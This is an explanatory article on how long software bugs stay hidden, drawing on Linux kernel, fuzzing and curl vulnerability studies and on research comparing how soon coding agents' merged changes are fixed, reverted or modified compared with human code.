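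Florian Westphal fixed the leak in August 2025 by checking whether netfilter had already saved the entry. To reproduce the bug, he had to run a test script in a loop for about 20 minutes. Qu thinks the bug lasted so long because nobody had run that particular test. The effect was also hard to trace, since little about a container that won't shut down suggests a miscounted connection.

### Why recent bugs seem short-lived

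Qu's figures by year appear to show enormous progress.

| Year the bug was introduced | Fixed within a year | Mean lifetime (years) | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0% | 9.9 | 1,033 |
| 2014 | 31% | 3.9 | 3,991 |
| 2018 | 54% | 1.7 | 11,334 |
| 2022 | 69% | 0.8 | 11,090 |

Qu warned that right-censoring distorts the averages. When she collected the data in January 2026, no bug introduced in 2022 could be more than about four years old. Any that stay hidden for ten years will enter the data in the 2030s and raise the average.

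She considered the share of bugs fixed within a year a fairer comparison, and called its rise from 0 to 69 percent real progress. But the 0 percent is probably a result of when developers adopted the tag. Developers who fixed a 2010 bug within a year did so by 2011, when hardly anyone used the standard format, so a bug from 2010 could enter the data only if it survived until about 2013. The 31 percent for 2014 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because tagging was still spreading.

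Right-censoring also affects the 69 percent figure, which is a share of only the 2022 bugs found so far. About 7,650 of those bugs were fixed within a year. If developers eventually find another 3,000 bugs from 2022, the share will drop to 54 percent, the same as the current figure for 2018. Some of the improvement may still be real. Qu attributes the improvement to the fuzzing program behind Syzbot, which Google released in 2015, and to tools that detect memory errors while the kernel runs.

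Bug counts from the Linux news site LWN show the effect of right-censoring. In 2022, LWN compared the number of bugs introduced in each kernel release with the number fixed in it. Developers seemed to be fixing more bugs than they introduced from release 5.0 (2019) on. When Corbet (2025) repeated the analysis in *Development statistics for 6.17*, that turning point had moved to release 5.8. Developers had since found more bugs from 5.0, so that release now appeared to have introduced more bugs than it fixed.

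The turning point will probably keep moving, because people go on finding bugs introduced in a release for years after it comes out, while the number of bugs it fixed is known on the day. Release 6.17, from September 2025, fixed 245 bugs from the release before it and two that had been there since the start of the Git history. Corbet noted that the turning point had moved by only eight releases while the kernel went through sixteen. He wrote that one can draw all kinds of conclusions from this with "enough handwaving."

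### Estimating lifetimes when some bugs remain

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for measuring the time until an event, including cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. The most common method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates the share of bugs that last longer than a given age t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which someone fixed a bug

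Here n is the number of bugs still present and under observation just before that age, and d is the number fixed at that age.

Suppose the mail-order firm runs a checking tool on every old version of its program and finds six bugs. Developers fixed three of them, when the bugs were 2, 6 and 24 months old. The other three are still in the program and are now 4, 12 and 36 months old.

| Age at fix | Bugs under observation (n) | Fixed (d) | Share that survive this age | Estimated share that last longer |
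|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 × 3/4 = 63% |
| 24 months | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 31% |

The bug that is now 4 months old counts in the first row, because the firm knows it survived 2 months, but not in the second, because nobody knows whether it will survive 6. The estimated share falls below half at 24 months, so that is the estimated median lifetime. Looking only at the three fixed bugs would have given a median of 6 months.

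The method assumes that the newest bugs will stay hidden about as long as older ones did. If the firm has recently begun to test its program much more thoroughly, the estimate will be too long for new bugs.

The "Fixes:" tags alone aren't enough for this calculation. The firm could include its three unfixed bugs because the checking tool had listed them, but an undiscovered kernel bug has no tag and isn't on any list. To use Kaplan–Meier on the kernel, researchers have to find the unfixed bugs some other way.

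Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *Faults in Linux 2.6*, used a program that searches source code for certain kinds of mistake, such as failing to release a lock. They ran it on every version of the kernel from December 2003 to July 2011 and confirmed 3,146 faults by hand, whether or not developers had noticed them. The estimated mean lifetime was 2.5 to 3.0 years, and the median was about 2 years. This median is almost three times Qu's, probably in part because it accounts for faults that nobody had fixed. The two studies also cover different periods and kinds of bug. Fault types that are likely to crash or hang the kernel in normal use had shorter mean lifetimes, some as short as one year.

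Bugs also disappear when developers delete the code that contains them. In the study by Palix and colleagues, 12 percent of the faults that disappeared did so because someone removed the whole file. If nobody had noticed a fault by then, it never got a fix or a tag, so it isn't counted in the averages calculated from tags, even if it was in the kernel for years.

*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a much longer estimate, a median of 1,976 days (5.4 years) from introduction to fix. It covers 6,464 security vulnerabilities in the kernel's long-term versions, which receive fixes for years after release. The median ranged from about 3 years in the newest of these versions to more than 7 in the oldest.

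This doesn't mean that security bugs hide eight times as long as other bugs, because Przymus and colleagues counted a vulnerability once for each long-term version it affected and measured the time until developers had copied the fix into that version. Bugs that developers catch within a few weeks usually don't reach a long-term version. The researchers also left out cases with no recorded fix date, which may have removed some of the longest-lived vulnerabilities.

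### How fast fixes arrive after a release

For *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel*, a post on Shape of Code, Derek Jones used *A dataset of Linux Kernel commits* (2024), which Maes Bermejo, Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues compiled at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Spain. It includes more than 90,000 pairs of commits, labeled by kernel developers, in which one commit introduced a bug and the other fixed it. Jones grouped the bugs by the release in which they first appeared and counted how many had been fixed by each day afterward, instead of averaging their lifetimes.

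Across 53 releases, Jones found that on average 42 percent of the fixes made after a release came within 200 days. This agrees fairly well with Qu's median of 0.7 years, or about 256 days. Developers work on a release for about 80 days, so 200 days after it comes out, its bugs are between 200 and 280 days old. The 42 percent also leaves out fixes made before the release, and including them would bring it closer to half.

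After the first 200 days, fixes became steadily rarer. Jones found that the total grew roughly with the cube root of time:

total fixes ∝ days^0.34

At this rate, doubling the number of fixed bugs takes almost eight times as long. If developers have fixed 500 of a release's bugs after 200 days, they will reach 1,000 after about 1,540 days, or 4.2 years. The formula has no upper limit, so it can't predict how many bugs a release contains. A statement such as "90 percent of the bugs are gone after five years" would need an estimate of the total from another source. The lack of a limit also means that the mean lifetime will keep rising as long as researchers keep counting fixes.

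Jones also noticed that the number of fixes jumped for releases after 3.14, which came out in March 2014. Fixes within 200 days increased sevenfold and later fixes threefold. He wondered whether Linux had gained users or fuzzing had become more common. The spread of the tag explains the jump at least as well. It would have affected the count of early fixes most, because developers made the later fixes when tagging was already more common.

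### Gaps in the tags

Qu found about 448,000 kernel commits that mention a fix in some form, and only 28 percent have a proper tag. The share for recent bugs is probably higher, since the total includes many commits from before 2013 and some that fix only a spelling mistake or a compiler warning. Still, the untagged fixes could differ from the tagged ones. Qu thinks developers trace serious bugs more carefully. Developers may also give up more often on tracing very old bugs, because their origins are harder to find. That would make the average lifetime look too short.

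Tagging habits differ between subsystems too. A reader commented on the LWN article that networking maintainers insisted on tags before others did. Many other subsystems merge a correction into the original commit while the code is still waiting to enter the kernel. The bug then leaves no trace, but in networking the same bug would count as very short-lived. Comparisons between subsystems therefore partly reflect how their maintainers work.

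The commit that a tag names may only roughly date the mistake. Przymus and colleagues found that kernel maintainers often combine many small changes into one large commit before accepting them. The median commit that introduced a vulnerability added 56 lines, compared with 4 for the median fix. The developer may have written the faulty line months before the date on the combined commit.

A bug can also remain after developers first try to fix it. In January 2024, a netfilter maintainer added a check for mismatched field lengths, although he hadn't managed to make the mismatch crash the kernel. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check. The faulty code dated from January 2020, so the bug lasted four years counting to the first fix and five counting to the second. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that developers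 corrected most incomplete security fixes in the kernel within 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days. Bai and colleagues found that at least 4.1 percent of fixes for bugs reported by Syzbot repaired an earlier fix.

### How much of a lifetime is repair time

Qu describes her figures as the time before discovery, but she measured up to the date of the fix. Syzbot's records give an idea of how much time this adds. Their median time from first crash to fix is 35 days, which is short compared with a median lifetime of about 256 days. However, Syzbot's bugs are a different set from Qu's, and the time to fix them varies widely.

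Data races, a common type of race condition, had one of the shortest median waits for a fix in Syzbot's records, at 15 days. Race conditions had the longest lifetimes in Qu's data, so they evidently spend nearly all that time undiscovered. BPF bugs had the shortest mean lifetime of the subsystems Qu listed, at 1.1 years, but the longest median wait for a fix in Syzbot's records, at 212 days, so repair may account for a large part of their lifetime.

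### Guessing where a bug came from

Most software projects have nothing like the kernel's tags, so researchers have to work out for themselves which commit introduced a bug. They usually use the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

1. Find the commits that fix bugs, usually by matching them to reports in the project's bug tracker.
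2. For each line that a fix removed or changed, look up the commit that last changed that line before the fix.
3. Discard any of these commits that can't be the cause, such as those made after someone had reported the bug.

SZZ gives the correct lifetime of 512 days for the mail-order firm's rounding bug, because the fix replaced the line that dropped fractions of a cent and a developer had last changed that line on day 0. But if another developer had renamed a variable in the same line on day 300, basic SZZ would date the bug from that harmless change and give a lifetime of 212 days.

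SZZ finds nothing if the fix only adds lines. If the firm's order form accepted negative quantities, a developer would fix it by adding a check, leaving no old line to look up. Lyu and colleagues found that 17 percent of tagged kernel fixes only add lines. In more than 13 percent of cases, the commit that introduced the bug had changed none of the files that the fix changed. One such commit changed a constant used in several files, but its author forgot to update one of those files.

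Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ against the tags. The original version was correct for 42 percent of the commits it flagged as introducing bugs (precision) and found 58 percent of the commits it should have flagged (recall). No version scored above 60 percent on either measure, so a lifetime based on SZZ is unreliable for any single bug. Averages over thousands of bugs may be more reliable if overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

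AI agents have recently done much better. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested several methods on a sample of kernel fixes. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The 2005 algorithm scored 0.54, and the best earlier method, from 2025, scored 0.64. An agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.81. It picked short pieces of text from the fix and its description, searched earlier commits for them, and read the matches.

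To rule out memorized answers, Risse and Böhme also tested a closely related agent on 100 fixes made after the model's training data ended. The agent scored 0.81 on those as well.

In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 79 bug fixes from Java projects and let it search each project's history freely. In about 80 percent of runs, it read the list of past commits before looking at any individual change, so it could find causes in files that the fix never touched. It scored 0.77. The researchers then examined its mistakes and found that some of the reference answers, which came from the projects' own developers, were wrong or ambiguous. After they corrected these answers, the score rose to 0.94.

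## How long bugs hide in other software, and why some last for years

Outside the kernel, estimates of how long bugs last range from about 5 days to about 8 years. The lowest is for bugs that an automated service found in open-source programs, and the highest is for security flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Estimates differ largely because the studies cover different bugs and use different start and end points to measure how long they last.

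| Bugs counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs OSS-Fuzz reported | The service's own builds begin to fail | The service files a report | Median 5 days |
| Bugs OSS-Fuzz reported | Estimated commit that introduced the bug | Commit that fixed it | Median 324 days |
| Bugs in 16 Java and Python projects | Oldest version in which the bug's test fails | Fix | Many a day or less, others months or years |
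| Security flaws in hundreds of open-source projects | Estimate that tends to be too recent | Fix | Median 438 days |
| Security flaws in large open-source projects | Estimated introduction | Fix | Mean over 4 years |
| Security flaws in curl | Commit that its maintainer identified by hand | Publication of the flaw | Median 7 years, mean 8 |

### Ordinary bugs

Researchers often try out debugging tools on Defects4J and BugsInPy, two collections of real bugs from open-source Java and Python projects. Each bug comes with a test that fails while the bug is present. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, Callaghan and colleagues dated each bug from the oldest version in which its test failed. Many bugs lasted less than a day. Among the rest, grouped into ranges that double in width, the most common lifetime was 256 to 512 days in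 the Java projects and 128 to 256 days in the Python ones. These figures are too low because some bugs existed in older versions where the test couldn't reveal them.

Because bugs last this long, their lifetimes overlap. Of 330 Java versions in the study, only 15 contained exactly one known bug. Most versions in either language had between 3 and 10, while pandas, a library for analyzing data, averaged 48.5 per version. Large changes often introduced many bugs at once, and developers then fixed them one at a time over many later versions.

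Tse-Hsun Chen and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, measured delay in releases instead of days. They called a bug dormant if it entered the software in one version and nobody reported it until after a later version came out. In 20 Apache Software Foundation projects, 33 percent of the bugs introduced in a version were dormant, and about 19 percent of the bugs reported in a version came from an earlier one. The number of bugs reported in a version is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

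Chen and colleagues also found that developers fixed dormant bugs faster than other bugs, in a median of 5 days compared with 8. More experienced developers worked on the dormant bugs, so the shorter time doesn't show that those bugs were easier to fix.

Researchers can also study delay by planting bugs, so they know exactly when each one entered the code. In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) planted 131,308 small artificial faults in 13 Java projects. They then followed the roughly 11 percent that the projects' tests missed through the next year of changes to the code and tests. Most of these faults went uncaught that year, and those that tests did catch took 104 days on average. The average would probably be much higher over a longer period. Sohn and colleagues cite earlier work by Cabral and colleagues in which real faults lasted between 90 days and 11 years.

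### Bugs found by fuzzing

OSS-Fuzz detects bugs a median of 5 days after they are introduced, but the time varies widely by kind of bug. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 34 days for flaky bugs, which don't reliably recur when the fuzzer repeats the same input. The median was 0.6 days for fuzz blockers, which crash a program so often that the fuzzer can't get past them, and 4.8 days for bugs in neither group. It was 1.8 days for memory leaks and 32 days for timeouts, in which a program runs for too long. Fuzzers look for inputs that reach new code, but a loop that runs a million times reaches no more code than one that runs twice, so this search gives them little guidance toward timeouts.

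*What Happens When We Fuzz?* reports a median of 324 days for bugs from the same service. Slow repairs don't explain the difference, since developers committed a fix a median of 2 days after detection. Most of it probably comes from when each study starts counting. OSS-Fuzz keeps old builds of each program and searches them to find when a crash first appeared. Ding and Le Goues counted from that point, so they couldn't include any time before the service's first build. The later study used SZZ to date the commits that introduced the bugs, and 47 percent of the bugs it traced were older than their project's first report from OSS-Fuzz.

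Neither median is exact. SZZ often identifies the wrong commit, and the researchers could calculate lifetimes for only 8,048 of the 44,102 reports they collected. Five days is a reasonable estimate of how long a fuzzer takes to detect that a program has started to crash, while 324 days is closer to how long the faulty code had existed.

### Security flaws

Frank Li and Vern Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated that security flaws in open-source projects lasted 438 days. According to *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, this figure is the median of the projects' median lifetimes, so a project with two flaws counts as much as one with two hundred. Buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, had a median of 781 days. The method gives a lower bound, so the true lifetimes were probably longer.

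Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this bias in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Their method can't reliably date a single flaw, but its errors mostly cancel out over a large sample. The average lifetime was more than 4 years, ranging from about 2 years in Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about 7 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, for which the median is 69 percent of the mean. A mean of 4 years would imply a median of about 2.8 years, more than twice Li and Paxson's figure.

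Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed each year was rising because the code was getting older.

### The record from curl

More than 30 billion devices use curl, including phones, cars and servers, according to SecurityWeek. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, searches the project's history by hand for the commit that introduced each confirmed security flaw. This is slow but should be more reliable than the automated SZZ method.

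In *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, a post from December 2024, Stenberg announced a flaw that he said had lasted 9,039 days, a record for curl. A month later, he tested old versions more thoroughly, found that the flaw had entered the code much more recently, and withdrew the record.

The typical age of curl's flaws has changed little in five years. In April 2021, *fixed vulnerabilities were once created* (Stenberg, 2021) gave an average of more than 2,700 days, or over seven years. In December 2024, the median for 161 flaws was 2,583 days, also about seven years. By mid-2025 the median had dropped to about six years, but Stenberg thought it was too early to tell whether this would last (*more views on curl vulnerabilities*). In his newsletter of May 8, 2026, *Daniel's week*, he reported that the median was back at seven years, with an average of eight, and called the trend rather stable.

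Twelve of the 167 curl flaws known in 2025 had lasted more than 20 years, and a lack of testing doesn't explain this. In November 2024, curl's automated builds and tests kept more than nine machines busy around the clock, and OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing the program since 2017. The security company Aisle, quoted in SecurityWeek, believes that the easy bugs in curl "are long gone" and that the rest are in places such as old protocol code and forgotten code paths.

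### Faults that almost never cause a failure

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data that help explain how a bug can survive so much use. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, he estimated how often each known fault in nine IBM products would cause a failure for a single customer. About a third would do so only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation, and a few percent caused most of the failures.

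The more people use a program, the sooner a rare fault shows up. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of operation will cause one about every five years if 1,000 customers run the program, and about once a century if 50 do. Even then, the customer may restart the program without reporting it, and a developer who does receive a report may not be able to reproduce the failure.

Adams concluded that most customers gain little from installing fixes for faults they haven't run into. Similarly, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (November 2026) that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has ever encountered.

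### A mixture of easy and hard bugs

Suppose each bug has the same small chance of surfacing every day, but this chance differs from bug to bug. If a bug surfaces at a constant rate of r per day, the average wait is 1/r days, and the probability that it is still hidden after t days is:

S(t) = e^(−rt)

For a program with two groups of bugs, the share still hidden is a weighted sum, where p is the share of bugs in the easy group:

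S(t) = p × e^(−r₁t) + (1 − p) × e^(−r₂t)

Suppose a program starts with 1,000 bugs. Of these, 600 are easy to find, with an average wait of 10 days, and 400 are hard, with an average wait of 2,000 days. The average wait for all 1,000 is 806 days. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every bug had that same average wait.

| Time since developers wrote the bugs | Easy bugs found | Hard bugs found | Total found | Total if all bugs were alike |
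|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 379 | 2 | 381 | 12 |
| 30 days | 570 | 6 | 576 | 37 |
| 90 days | 600 | 18 | 618 | 106 |
| 1 year | 600 | 67 | 667 | 364 |
| 5 years | 600 | 239 | 839 | 896 |
| 10 years | 600 | 336 | 936 | 989 |

About 57 bugs surface on the first day. After 90 days, 382 remain, but people find only about one every five days. Half the bugs surface within 18 days, but the mixed program still has 64 hidden bugs after ten years. It would have 11 if all its bugs were alike.

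The longer a bug has been hidden, the longer it will probably stay hidden, because most of the easy bugs are found early. A new bug in this program stays hidden for 806 days on average. If it is still hidden after 30 days, there is a 93 percent chance that it belongs to the hard group, and it will stay hidden for about 1,860 more days on average, even though the bug itself hasn't changed.

Real programs have many groups instead of two, and a wide spread of rates makes the slowdown last longer. This could produce something like the pattern Jones found in the kernel, where fixing twice as many bugs takes almost eight times as long.

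### How well the model fits

Bug lifetimes in Defects4J and BugsInPy fit a mixture of rates better than a single rate. Callaghan and colleagues found that the best-fitting exponential curve, which assumes a single rate, predicted too few long-lived bugs. They also found a separate peak of bugs that developers had fixed on the same day.

Ding and Le Goues, by contrast, describe the detection times in OSS-Fuzz as exponential, citing a statistical test with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸. In such a test, a very small p-value normally means that the data do not fit the curve. Their result is therefore not good evidence for a single detection rate, especially since the median detection time was 0.6 days for fuzz blockers and 34 days for flaky bugs.

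The roughly exponential lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found are stronger evidence against a mixture of easy and hard bugs, but they don't rule it out. In the example, nearly all the bugs left after 90 days are hard ones, so the remaining time until they're found follows a single exponential curve. Security flaws in released software have usually survived review and testing, so most of them may be hard bugs too.

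Fuzzing records also show old bugs gradually being cleared out. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* reports that new bug reports declined over time in 95 percent of 562 projects. In systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux computers, OSS-Fuzz found 58 bugs in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. When the researchers excluded bugs that existed before fuzzing began, only 52 percent of projects had a decline. Most of the decline evidently came from clearing out old bugs, while developers kept adding new ones.

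### How the choice of bugs changes the answer

A researcher could get a median of 8 days, 18 days or 4 years from the 1,000 imaginary bugs, depending on which ones they count. If they stop after a year, they will have seen 667 bugs, with a median wait of 8 days. The true median for all 1,000 is 18 days. If the program comes out on day 90 and they count only bugs that reached users, the median lifetime is about 1,476 days, or 4 years.

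Real studies differ in similar ways. The curl figures cover only flaws that reached a released version, so they exclude a mistake that a reviewer caught the next morning. The collections of Java and Python bugs include mistakes that lasted less than a day. A median of seven years for curl's flaws therefore doesn't mean that a typical mistake in curl lasts that long, and Stenberg doesn't record the ages of ordinary bugs.

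This selection may explain the long lifetimes of security flaws better than their severity does. Many such flaws cause no trouble in normal use and appear only when someone deliberately sends the program strange input. If few people are looking for a particular flaw, the chance that someone finds it on a given day is close to zero, however much damage an attacker could do with it.

### Bugs that other code conceals

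In the model, a bug's chance of surfacing stays the same, but in practice changes elsewhere can raise it suddenly. In the SyzRetrospector study of kernel bugs, Bursey and colleagues found that 68 percent of 559 bugs had been impossible for Syzbot to find for part of the time they existed. The table shows what made each bug findable.

| What made the bug findable | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since Syzbot could have found it from the start | 178 | 32% |
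| New instructions that told Syzbot how to call part of the kernel | 127 | 23% |
| A change elsewhere in the kernel | 118 | 21% |
| A fix for another bug that had been in the way | 79 | 14% |
| Another improvement to the fuzzer | 55 | 10% |
| A better error detector in the kernel | 2 | Under 1% |

One of the bugs was in the driver for a Thrustmaster joystick. The driver kept using the address of memory that the kernel had already released. This was always a mistake, but the address usually pointed to memory that was still valid, so the kernel's error detector didn't report it. Then developers changed how Btrfs, a file system, compressed some of its data. The driver's old address happened to point into that data, and after the compression it pointed past the end. Syzbot could now detect the mistake, although the driver hadn't changed.

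In another case, a bug in KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, could be found only in a very unusual configuration. A much more common KVM bug kept stopping the fuzzer before it found this one. Developers fixed the common bug on May 28, 2021, and Syzbot found the rare one three months later.

The average of 331 days out of Syzbot's reach includes the third of the bugs that were always within reach. Without them, the average was about 486 days. A faster fuzzer would shorten only the 74 days that the average bug then spent within reach. To shorten the time out of reach, developers can write instructions for parts of the kernel that Syzbot doesn't yet cover, as they did for 20 file systems in 2020. Bursey and colleagues thought it would be hard to do much about the 35 percent of bugs that a kernel change or another bug had concealed, because nobody can tell in advance which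 change will reveal a bug.

These averages are probably too low. Bursey and colleagues didn't count time before Syzbot began in July 2017, which shortens the first period for older bugs. They also had to leave out about half of the 1,159 bugs they collected, often because they couldn't reproduce them. Bugs that are hard to reproduce usually take longer to find. When they checked 50 results by hand, 44 were correct, and most of the errors were small compared with the averages.

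A bug's age is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Syzbot found the six-year-old memory leak described earlier soon after it could test that file system.

### When a team can judge its own changes

In 2025 Stenberg concluded that, because curl's security flaws take so long to surface, the project will have to wait many years to measure how today's changes affect the number of flaws. He added that nobody can know exactly how long the wait will be.

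A rough calculation supports him. Suppose developers normally add 20 security flaws a year, and a new kind of review cuts this to 10. If each flaw has a constant chance of surfacing, and half surface within seven years, about 18 percent will surface within two years. After two years, the team would expect to know of 3.6 of the flaws added in a year without the new review and 1.8 of those added in a year with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After seven years, the expected numbers would be 10 and 5, which is still not conclusive.

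The number of known flaws in old versions of curl also keeps growing. In 2025, Stenberg knew of 87 flaws in a release from the end of 2013. In *A curl mountain movie*, Stenberg (2026) counted 101 in version 7.34.0, released in December 2013. The total for all versions had grown from 167 to 206, so roughly a third of the newly published flaws had been present in a release more than 12 years old. Recent versions appear to have far fewer flaws, but Stenberg expects the counts for at least the last six to ten years to change as more reports arrive.

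The cause of an improvement may remain unclear long afterward. Version 7.51.0 of curl, released in 2016, has eleven fewer known flaws than the version before it, probably in part because it was the first release after an outside security audit. But Stenberg found no change in the code or the project's methods that explains why the numbers kept falling, and curl didn't join OSS-Fuzz until 2017.

Some comparisons are possible sooner. Stenberg looked at the share of curl's flaws that a language with better protection against memory errors would have prevented. This share appears to have fallen over the past six or seven years. Undiscovered flaws could change the result, but he thinks memory mistakes are, if anything, easier to find than other kinds. If so, they should be overrepresented among the flaws already found in recent code, and the real decline may be larger than it looks.

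A team can also track its ordinary bugs. Many of these surface within days or months, so if a new review method cuts them by half, the team will find out fairly soon. But the early reports will be mostly about easy bugs, and a method that catches a missing check in one line may miss a flaw that depends on three old features working together. It will take years to find out whether both kinds have declined equally, and until then the team can only assume that they have.

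## Do coding agents' mistakes surface sooner or later than human ones?

Nobody has yet compared how long agents' bugs and people's bugs stay hidden. The available studies mainly measure how soon developers fix, undo or rewrite merged code. They suggest that agents' changes need somewhat more correction in the first months, but they don't show whether developers find agents' mistakes sooner than human ones.

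Most of this research draws on AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. The agents are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. AIDev also contains about 6,600 human pull requests, nearly all from repositories that also used agents.

### Fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for follow-up fixes, which are later changes that correct a mistake introduced by a merged pull request. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for another one labeled "fix" that changed at least one of the same files. They found one for 22.9 percent of agent merges. They then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgments, to classify whether the second change corrected the first. Only 4.5 percent of agent merges had a verified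 fix.

The researchers compared agent and human merges from the same period. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68 percent) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34 percent). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.39, because so few merges were followed by a fix.

A higher rate of early fixes for agents' changes could mean that agents make more mistakes or that their mistakes surface sooner. Suppose agents and people each make 1,000 changes, and within a month developers find 37 bugs in the agents' changes and 23 in the people's. If each group introduced 100 bugs, the agents' bugs are surfacing sooner. If agents introduced 160 and people 100, developers found about 23 percent of each, so both kinds are surfacing equally fast. The timing of the fixes slightly favors the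 explanation that agents make more mistakes, since for both groups half of the fixes in the first 30 days came in the first week.

A 30-day window also misses nearly all the bugs that hide for a long time. In the model program described earlier, only 6 of the 576 bugs found in the first 30 days are hard ones. If an agent wrote twice as many hard bugs, the 30-day count would rise only to 582. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that they miss slow fixes and fixes in other files, and they treat their percentages as minimums.

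The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes, while people opened 27.4 percent. A developer who sees an error can ask the agent for another pull request, so these figures don't measure who noticed the mistakes. Within a repository, merges that had taken ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix. Changes that were harder to finish were evidently more likely to need more work once merged.

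### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and counted reverts, which are commits that undo earlier ones. The revert rate was 11.5 percent for people, 6.1 percent for Codex and 14.5 percent for Devin. The other three agents had rates between 10.5 and 12.5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

These rates are probably too high. Kraishan counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file if their messages described a revert. In a busy file, such a commit may have undone somebody else's work. The human revert rate is almost five times the rate of verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for people, even though Kraishan's window is only three times as long and many fixes don't undo a whole change.

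Codex's low rate is also hard to interpret because at least 8,000 of its 17,756 changes came from repositories with no human changes in the sample. In the 30-day data, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes of the five agents, at 5.5 percent.

Kraishan found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But this measure divides the commits to one file by the size of the whole pull request, and Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Three follow-up commits to a file therefore give a score of 0.6 for a typical Claude Code pull request and 5.8 for a typical human one.

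### How long lines stay unchanged

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 repositories. It tracked each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the study ended on December 31, 2025. Every line was added at least five months before that date.

Developers may change a line that has no bug. If the sales tax rises, for example, the mail-order firm's developer has to change a line that was correct until then. A buggy line can also stay unchanged, as the line that dropped fractions of a cent did for 512 days.

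The researchers summarized their results as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that developers will change a line on a given day if they haven't changed it before, and the ratio is the hazard for agent lines divided by the hazard for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines tend to stay unchanged for longer. The ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. If developers changed 1 percent of the unchanged human lines on a given day, they would change 0.83 percent of the unchanged agent lines.

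If the ratio stays constant, it also links the shares of lines that survive:

share of agent lines unchanged = (share of human lines unchanged)^(hazard ratio)

By the end of the study, 65.5 percent of the human-written lines and 72 percent of the agent-written lines were unchanged. The formula gives 0.655^0.83, or about 70 percent, for the agent-written lines.

The ratio fell over time, from 1.01 in the first 14 days to 0.85 from day 14 to day 90 and 0.65 afterward. The nearly equal rates in the first two weeks don't contradict the higher rate of early fixes for agents, because verified fixes are a small part of all the changes developers make.

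The low ratio after day 90 could mean that agent code works well, or that developers seldom have a reason to open it. Test files contained 35.6 percent of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code but 24.1 percent of the human lines, and developers change test code later than other code. Accounting for test files and each file's history raised the overall ratio to 0.88.

Timing may explain some of the difference too. The typical pull request from these four agents was merged in mid-June 2025, about ten weeks after the typical human one. When the researchers compared only code merged into the same repository in the same month, the ratio for the four agents was 0.96, with a wide interval from 0.74 to 1.24. The main result also depends on weighting every pull request equally. If every line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate, and the overall ratio of 0.91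 is not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that developers did not change agent code sooner than human code.

Rahman and colleagues considered whether agent code might survive only because its bugs take longer to surface. If so, they reasoned, bug fixes would make up a larger share of the commits that changed it. The shares were similar, at 35.6 percent for agent code and 32.5 percent for human code, so they saw no sign of delayed bugs within their observation period. This is the most direct evidence available, but it's weak because undiscovered bugs don't lead to fixes.

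Later papers, including the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, cite an earlier version of this study for a different finding, that developers changed agent code for different reasons than human code. The current version shows that keyword matching can easily produce such a difference by mistake. The researchers sorted commits by keywords, including "auth" for security work. When the program also matched keywords inside longer words, it found "auth" in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. With this matching, the share of changes to agent code classed as preventive, such as tests and security work, rose from 3.9 to 29.7 percent.

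### How much depends on the method

The same team tested its conclusions in a second paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). They analyzed the lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to count a change in spacing. For the four agents other than Devin, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

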